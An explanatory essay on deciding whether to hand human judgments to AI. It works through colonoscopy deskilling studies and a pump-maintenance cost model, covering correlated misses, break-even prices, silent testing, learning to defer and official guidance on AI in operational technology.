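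The best-known recent evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. The doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% during the three months after. The study didn't assign doctors to the AI at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

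Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such drop in Norway. Thirteen doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, across 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which wasn't significantly different from their starting rate.

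The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a moderate loss of skill fits both sets of results. The Norwegian margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and the Polish margin includes a much smaller fall than the one observed. The Norwegian doctors had also used the AI for only about 130 colonoscopies each on average. The evidence so far covers only 32 doctors.

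People who are still learning may never acquire the skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites an experiment in which high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems than their classmates, then scored below them once the tutor was gone. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a study of 52 novice programmers in which those with AI help understood code less well and weren't significantly faster. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review that found several studies in which people did better while they had generative AI but no better, or sometimes worse, without it. A plant that hires inspectors after it adopts the AI may therefore have more to worry about than one whose inspectors have twenty years of experience.

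The cost of lost practice depends on what the plant expects of its inspectors. Suppose they only stand in when the AI is down, about one week a year, and their hit rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. The lower hit rate then costs the plant an extra 40,000 a year. That is small next to the roughly 780,000 a year that the sensitive AI saves compared with the inspectors, if the crew acts on every alarm. Lost practice costs far more if the plant relies on the inspectors every week to catch what the AI misses, or if the AI fails without anyone noticing.

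Some of the loss is preventable. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI, according to *Managing the Human Fallback*. A plant could have its inspectors write down a verdict on some pumps, including some that the AI would normally clear, before they see the AI's score. The inspectors would stay in practice, and the plant would have a running record of how often they are right without help.

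## Working out whether to hand over the judgment

An organisation can combine all these effects by estimating what each option would cost, including the option of carrying on as before. The steps are:

1. Name the exact judgment, what it sets off, and what now protects against its errors, such as a standby pump, an automatic shutdown or a person who walks past every day.
2. Measure the hit rate and false alarm rate of every option, including the current one, and turn them into weekly misses and false alarms at the real base rate.
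3. Give each kind of error a low, a middle and a high price.
4. Choose the best threshold for each option at those prices, within the number of alarms that people can handle.
5. Measure how often people act on true alarms and how often on false ones.
6. Estimate how often misses coincide, and price a joint miss separately.
7. Add up the expected cost of every option.
8. Report the break-even values: how far each uncertain number would have to move to change the choice.

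### The calculation for the pumps

The cost of a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance* (Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball, 2025) shows that acting on predictions beats waiting for breakdowns only if the share of alarms that are true exceeds the cost of a planned repair divided by the cost of a breakdown. If a planned pump repair costs 20,000 and a breakdown costs 100,000, more than 20% of alarms must be true. Only 19.4% of the quiet AI's alarms and 4.3% of the sensitive AI's are true, so if every alarm led straight to a full repair, using either AI would cost more than waiting for breakdowns.

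The condition is much easier to meet if a mechanic looks before repairing. A false alarm then costs only a fraction λ of a repair, and the condition becomes

repair cost / breakdown cost < true alarms / (true alarms + λ × false alarms)

If an inspection costs 500, λ is 2.5% and the right-hand side is 64% for the sensitive AI. It is therefore worth handing over the decision to open a pump and inspect it, but not the decision to repair it.

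The main protection against a miss is the standby. As before, suppose that the two failing pumps each week are a pair, and that the plant stops if both break down. A stoppage costs 1,000,000 on top of the two breakdowns. If the crew opens every flagged pump, an average week costs:

| | Misses | False alarms | Stoppages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, independent misses | 40,000 | 14,970 | 40,000 | 94,970 |
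| Quiet AI, independent misses | 80,000 | 2,495 | 160,000 | 242,495 |
| Sensitive AI, independent misses | 20,000 | 19,960 | 10,000 | 49,960 |
| Sensitive AI, misses always coincide | 20,000 | 19,960 | 100,000 | 139,960 |

The totals leave out wages, the price of the AI and the cost of planned repairs. By the joint-miss formula, each 0.1 of correlation between the sensitive AI's misses adds 9,000 a week to its total, which equals the inspectors' total at a correlation of about 0.5.

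Including the cost of stoppages also changes the best threshold. Each additional miss by the sensitive AI costs 100,000 for the breakdown, plus an average of 100,000 for stoppages, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI has missed the standby too. This doubles the cost of a miss and halves the threshold, from about 0.5% to 0.25%, so the engineers should ask the supplier for an even more sensitive setting.

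But they should do so only if the crew can open all the flagged pumps. If the crew has time to open only ten a week and picks them at random, the sensitive AI costs about 777,000 a week, while the quiet AI, which flags about six, costs 242,495.

If the crew acts on a share *r* of the alarms, chosen at random, and the AI's misses have a correlation of ρ, the weekly cost is

200,000 − 160,040*r* + 1,000,000 × (1 − 1.8*r* + (0.81 + 0.09ρ)*r*²)

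The last bracket is the chance that the crew repairs neither pump.

| Response rate | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49,960 | 72,460 | 94,960 |
| 95% | 68,987 | 89,293 | 109,600 |
| 90% | 92,064 | 110,289 | 128,514 |
| 80% | 150,368 | 164,768 | 179,168 |

The sensitive AI still costs less than the inspectors' 94,970 if the response rate is 90% or the correlation is 0.25, but not if both are true. A plant that checks each number separately could therefore approve an AI that raises its costs.

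Each break-even value below comes from changing one number and keeping the others as assumed. The comparison is again with inspectors whose misses are independent and whose flags the crew always follows.

| | Assumed | Sensitive AI is cheaper if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the AI's misses | 0 | below 0.50 |
| AI's hit rate | 90% | above 81% |
| AI's false alarm rate | 4% | below 13% |
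| Response rate | 100% | above 89% |
| Cost of a false alarm | 500 | below about 5,000 |
| Cost of a miss | 100,000 | any amount |
| Cost of a stoppage | 1,000,000 | any amount |

The prices matter more once the AI's misses are correlated. If *M* is the cost of a miss, *F* of a false alarm and *S* of a stoppage, the break-even correlation is

ρ = 1/3 + (0.2*M* − 9.98*F*) / (0.09*S*)

Suppose the plant's managers trust each price only to within a factor of two either way. At the prices least favourable to the AI, the break-even correlation is 0.33. At the most favourable, it is above 1, so the AI is the better choice even if its misses always coincide. The managers need more precise prices only if the actual correlation is higher than 0.33, because below that the AI is the better choice at any prices in their range.

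### How a more accurate AI can make things worse

The quiet AI is the most accurate option at the plant and costs two and a half times as much as the inspectors. Rare failures and costly misses explain that case, but there are other ways for it to happen:

| A more accurate AI can make things worse if | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| it raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures | hit rate on known failures, and the miss cost at which the ranking flips |
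| the test had a different share of failures from the plant | hit rate and false alarm rate, recombined at the real base rate |
| its warnings come too late to use | time from alarm to failure, compared with the time a repair takes |
| it flags more machines than the crew can open | flags per week against openings per week |
| people skip its alarms | response rates to true and to false alarms, counted separately |
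| its alarms crowd out others in a control room | alarms per ten minutes, before and after |
| its misses come together | joint misses among past failures, by pair, model and date |
| it misses what the people checking it also miss | cases that both got wrong when judging separately |
| people stop looking, or lose the skill | their hit rate on planted cases, without the AI |
| the machines or their surroundings change | both rates, by season, by model and after each overhaul |

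A plain accuracy comparison is enough if the AI has a higher hit rate and a lower false alarm rate than the people, its errors are no more correlated than theirs, and people behave as they did before. The AI is then better at every base rate, whatever each kind of error costs. The comparison is also enough if the AI is more accurate at every possible mix of failing and sound pumps, since that can happen only if both rates are better.

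Neither setting of the pump AI passes this test, because the quiet one misses more than the inspectors do and the sensitive one raises more false alarms. But using the sensitive setting on a random 70% of the pumps and the quiet one on the rest would give a hit rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 2.95%, against the inspectors' 80% and 3%. A single threshold between the two would usually do at least as well, so it is worth asking for more thresholds before arguing at length about prices. The plant would still have to check the correlation and the crew's behaviour.

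### Collecting the evidence

The safest test is silent running. The AI scores every pump each week, nobody at the plant sees the scores, and the inspectors carry on as usual. Afterwards the engineers compare the AI's scores and the inspectors' judgments with what happened to the pumps.

People deciding whether to hand over a judgment should set the AI's threshold on older data before they test it. Otherwise they may credit the AI with an improvement that comes only from raising more alarms. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, trained a model on simulated robots in two ways. Weighting the training by the consequences of failure raised the share of severe events the model predicted from 85.1% to 99.8%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 14.3% to 49.9%. When Ferzana used separate data to set both versions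 to the same false alarm rate, they caught 98.4% and 98.6% of severe events, so nearly all of the gain had come from the threshold.

Silent running has to last long enough to include enough failures. If the AI catches 45 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate runs from 78% to 97%, which includes the break-even value of 81%. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%, which is entirely above break-even. Collecting 100 failures takes the plant about a year, and the inspectors' hit rate also has to be measured on enough failures. Replaying recordings of old failures can shorten the wait, provided that the AI wasn't trained on them.

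Running the AI silently can't measure how people respond to its alarms, because they never see them. To measure that, the company has to introduce the AI in stages and keep a comparison group. It should choose at random which sites go first, because managers would tend to pick the sites with the keenest crews or the worst pumps. It should also assign whole crews to one group or the other. A crew that has spent the morning on the AI's false alarms may respond more slowly to the inspectors' flags in the afternoon, and comparing pumps within one crew would hide that effect.

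One plant is too small for such a trial to show much. If half of its pumps had the sensitive AI, the company would expect a missed failure every ten weeks in that half and every five weeks in the other. The trial would need about four and a half years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that gave the AI to ten plants and kept ten as they were would need about 12 weeks. In that time, the ten AI plants would have about one stoppage if the AI's misses were independent and about 12 if they always coincided. The response rate is quicker to measure, since a single plant gets about 42 alarms a week, but only about two are true.

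A trial of a few months is unlikely to include the worst cold spell or a new model of pump, so engineers have to test those on purpose. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on a Volvo car engine. Six teams built diagnosis systems from four hours of data that included only a few sizes of fault. In that data, some sensors had errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. Jung and colleagues then tested the systems on 17 further runs with faults of other sizes.

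All six systems did well on the fault-free run. In the runs with faults, four of them detected most of the faults but raised many false alarms, probably because the air pressure and temperature differed from those in training. Most systems were also worse at naming the faulty part when the fault sizes differed more from those in training. A plant that tested such a system only on fault-free engines would have missed these problems. Jung and colleagues also kept the exact scoring rules from the teams so that nobody could tailor a system to them. A plant can do the same with its suppliers.

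### Why maintenance records mislead

To run any of these tests, the engineers need to know which pumps were really failing, and the obvious source is the maintenance record. A pump that the crew repairs in time never breaks down, so if the engineers count only breakdowns as failures, they will count every true alarm that led to a timely repair as false.

Suppose the crew opens every pump the sensitive AI flags. In an average week, the crew repairs 1.8 failing pumps, and the 0.2 that the AI missed break down. If we judged the AI by breakdowns alone, it would seem to have caught nothing and all its alarms would seem false, because the crew repaired the failing pumps the AI flagged before they could break down.

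Silent running reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the inspectors are still having pumps repaired. They catch 1.6 of the 2 failing pumps, so only the 0.4 they found hardest to spot break down. If the same pumps are hard for the AI, all 0.2 of its misses may be among them. It would then have flagged only half of the pumps that broke down, although it caught 90% of those that were failing.

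The error can also make the AI look better than it is. If the engineers count every repair as a failure prevented, each sound part that a crew replaces because the AI told it to will count as a success for the AI.

The records can do further harm if the supplier trains the next version on them. If a crew always repairs pumps that have a certain vibration pattern, pumps with that pattern will hardly ever break down in the records. A model trained on those records may learn that the pattern is harmless and stop raising the alarms that led to the repairs.

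The best remedy is to record what the mechanic finds. The mechanic notes the wear against a written standard, ideally without knowing whether the AI or an inspector flagged the pump, and keeps the part so somebody else can check it. This still leaves doubtful cases, such as a bearing that is worn but might have lasted another year. Where a pump has a sound standby and a breakdown would be cheap, the plant could leave a few such pumps running under close watch to see whether they fail, but it shouldn't do this where a failure could hurt somebody. The engineers also need to decide in advance how long after an alarm a failure still counts, since an alarm that comes ten days before the failure looks false in a weekly count.

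### Handing over part of the judgment

The plant can split the 1,000 pumps between the machine and a person. **Learning to defer** is a family of methods in which a system decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) defines the goal as minimising the total loss from the machine's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it passes on. Some versions also limit how much human time the system may use.

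For one pump, passing the case to an inspector is worthwhile if the visit lowers the expected cost by more than the visit costs. Stoppages aside, a pump with a 0.5% chance of failure costs about 500 on average whether the crew opens it or not. If an inspector with the usual error rates listens first, the expected cost falls to about 115, so the visit is worth about 380. At a 2% chance of failure, the visit is worth only about 75, because the crew would open the pump anyway and the inspector may wrongly clear it. At 3%, the visit raises the expected cost.

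If a visit costs 50, the AI should pass pumps with a chance of failure between about 0.08% and 2.1% to the inspectors, clear those below that range and send those above it straight to the crew. If the inspectors are busy and each visit delays others, raising its cost to 200, the range narrows to between 0.27% and 1.4%. A plant with fixed limits would send the wrong pumps to the inspectors in both busy and quiet weeks.

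Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on social media, where Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Platforms typically set two fixed thresholds, removing posts that score above the upper one, keeping those below the lower one, and sending the rest to a reviewer. Lykouris and Weng give two reasons why this wastes reviewers' time. First, a score is only an average for a group of posts, so a group with a middling score may be fairly uniform while one with a clearer score contains many exceptions, and reviewers do more good on the exceptions. Second, the numbers of posts and reviewers change from hour to hour, so fixed thresholds send reviewers too many posts at some times and too few at others.

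For each post, their rule compares the expected harm of relying on the AI's decision, over the time that people will see the post, with the delay that one more case causes. They estimate this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The system sends the post for review if the harm, suitably weighted, is larger. When reviewers become free, they work on the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

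Lykouris and Weng prove a bound on how far their rule falls short of the best that the available reviewers could do. If posts stay visible four times as long, the shortfall from using only AI or only people can grow fourfold, while the bound for their rule doubles. The proof assumes that reviewers always see the truth, but pump inspectors don't always see it.

They also address a problem that any plant with a partial handover will have. The AI learns only from the cases that people review, so it can't learn from its mistakes on the others. Their solution is to send reviewers some posts purely so that the system can learn from them, with at most one of these in a priority queue at a time to avoid using up the reviewers' capacity. Unlike a harmful post, a pump that the AI wrongly clears will eventually break down and reveal the mistake.

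A simple way for the pump plant to hand over part of the judgment is to use the AI's two existing settings. The roughly six pumps a week flagged at the quiet setting go straight to the crew. An inspector checks another 35 or so flagged only at the sensitive setting, and the AI clears the rest. If the inspectors' errors are independent of the AI's, this catches 84% of failures and raises about six false alarms a week. It costs about 60,600 a week, including stoppages. That is more than the 49,960 for using the AI alone at the sensitive setting, but the crew opens fewer than eight pumps a week instead of 42, which is feasible for a crew that can manage only ten.

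However, the inspectors may do worse on these borderline pumps than on their usual mix. If they caught only half of the failing pumps in this group, the cost would be about 115,500. They would have to catch at least about 60% for the arrangement to cost less than their present 94,970.

### Official guidance

Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by American and Australian agencies, published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI in the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They advise operators to ask first whether an established method would do the job. Operators should then test an AI on equipment built for testing, next on realistic equipment that isn't in production, and only then on the live plant. The agencies also tell operators to find out how an AI's false positives compare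 with the base rate of true ones, which an accuracy figure doesn't show.

CISA gives a fictional assessment of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The goals are 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and false alarms must be rare. The only risk listed is that the owner replaces equipment too early. The assessment leaves out missed failures, which are usually more expensive and would show up in the downtime figures only after the generators had failed.

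The agencies also recommend that operators set their own thresholds for going back to a system without AI. At the pump plant, the sensitive AI should miss about 0.8 failures every four weeks. If the plant went back to its inspectors whenever the AI missed four or more failures in four weeks, it would switch needlessly about once in eight years. But if the AI's hit rate fell to 60%, it would reach that threshold in only about 40% of four-week periods, so the plant might take two or three months to switch. The plant also can't switch back if the inspectors have left.

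The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because the models can make up plausible facts. Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, so a flat rule may now be too strict for some tasks. But a newer model's higher average accuracy wouldn't show how its errors cluster.

Official work on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment such as an automatic shutdown working correctly, is less settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and methods, distinguishes an AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards equipment run by an AI. If an ordinary pressure switch stops one of the pumps before it can burst, the AI's errors cost money, and the plant can reasonably weigh them by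 expected cost. If the AI does the switch's job, its errors can kill people. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, covers a planned specification that would set requirements for both arrangements.

In April 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a guide for critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) gives as one example a plant-monitoring AI whose operators watch for conditions in which it hasn't been verified. The document is a concept note open for comment, so an operator can't yet measure a system against it.

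### Objections to the procedure

A sceptical manager could rightly object that, for some inputs, whoever chooses the prices chooses the answer. If the sensitive AI's misses have a correlation of 0.6, the AI is cheaper than the inspectors only when a stoppage costs less than about 625,000. Someone who wanted the AI could argue for 500,000 and someone who didn't could argue for a million, and neither figure would look absurd.

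But people can't justify any answer they like by choosing the prices. An option with fewer misses, fewer false alarms and fewer stoppages than another looks better at any positive prices. Break-even values also show everyone how much a disputed price matters. The plant can make manipulation harder by writing down the price ranges before anyone sees the test results, and by having people who bear the losses help set them.

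However, a sensitivity test has to vary the whole cost. Ferzana reports that the benefit of cost weighting holds whatever the cost ratio, because even a mild ratio raised the share of severe events predicted from 85.1% to 96.0%. That share rises whenever a system gives more alarms, so an operator can't learn from the test whether the extra alarms are worth having.

Another objection is that people have the same faults, and nobody has measured them. This is often true, and it can favour the AI. If the inspectors' own misses have a correlation above about 0.28, the sensitive AI is cheaper even if its misses always coincide. If the inspectors catch 60% of failures on their ordinary rounds instead of 80%, they cost about 255,000 a week with stoppages included, compared with 139,960 for the AI in its worst case. A plant that requires a year of testing for the AI but takes its inspectors' hit rate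 from memory isn't comparing them fairly, and measuring the inspectors first may settle the matter.

But people can also make good contributions that go unmeasured. An inspector who comes to listen to a pump may notice an oil leak on the next one or a missing guard. CISA suggests training staff to use their own senses to check an AI's output. A test that records only verdicts on pumps leaves out these contributions, so the plant should log what else the inspectors find before it decides to do without them.

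The strongest objection is that delay does harm too, so an organisation that counts only the harm from adopting too early will wait too long. If the sensitive AI is as good as the illustration assumes and its misses are independent, each week of testing costs the plant about 45,000, or 2.3 million over a year of silent running. The plant would lose almost exactly as much by adopting the AI if its misses always coincided.

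The plant can avoid most of this loss by adding the AI before it removes anybody. The inspectors judge every pump without seeing the AI's scores, as in silent running, but the crew also opens any pump that the AI flags at its quiet setting. If the errors are independent, this misses 8% of failures and costs about 39,800 a week, which is less than the sensitive AI alone and less than half the cost of the inspectors alone. The crew opens only about five more pumps a week than it does now. If the AI catches nothing that the inspectors don't, the plant loses about 2,500 a week, though it could lose more if the inspectors grow careless because they know the AI is there.

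Under this arrangement the plant still pays its inspectors, and after a year or so of evidence it may decide they aren't worth their wages. Letting them go is much harder to undo than adding the AI was. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace workers gradually in critical infrastructure, leaving fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course. They want operators to build in safeguards now, before doing so becomes too expensive. The losses from delay are a good reason for the plant to start using the AI's alarms early, but not to rush into letting the inspectors go.
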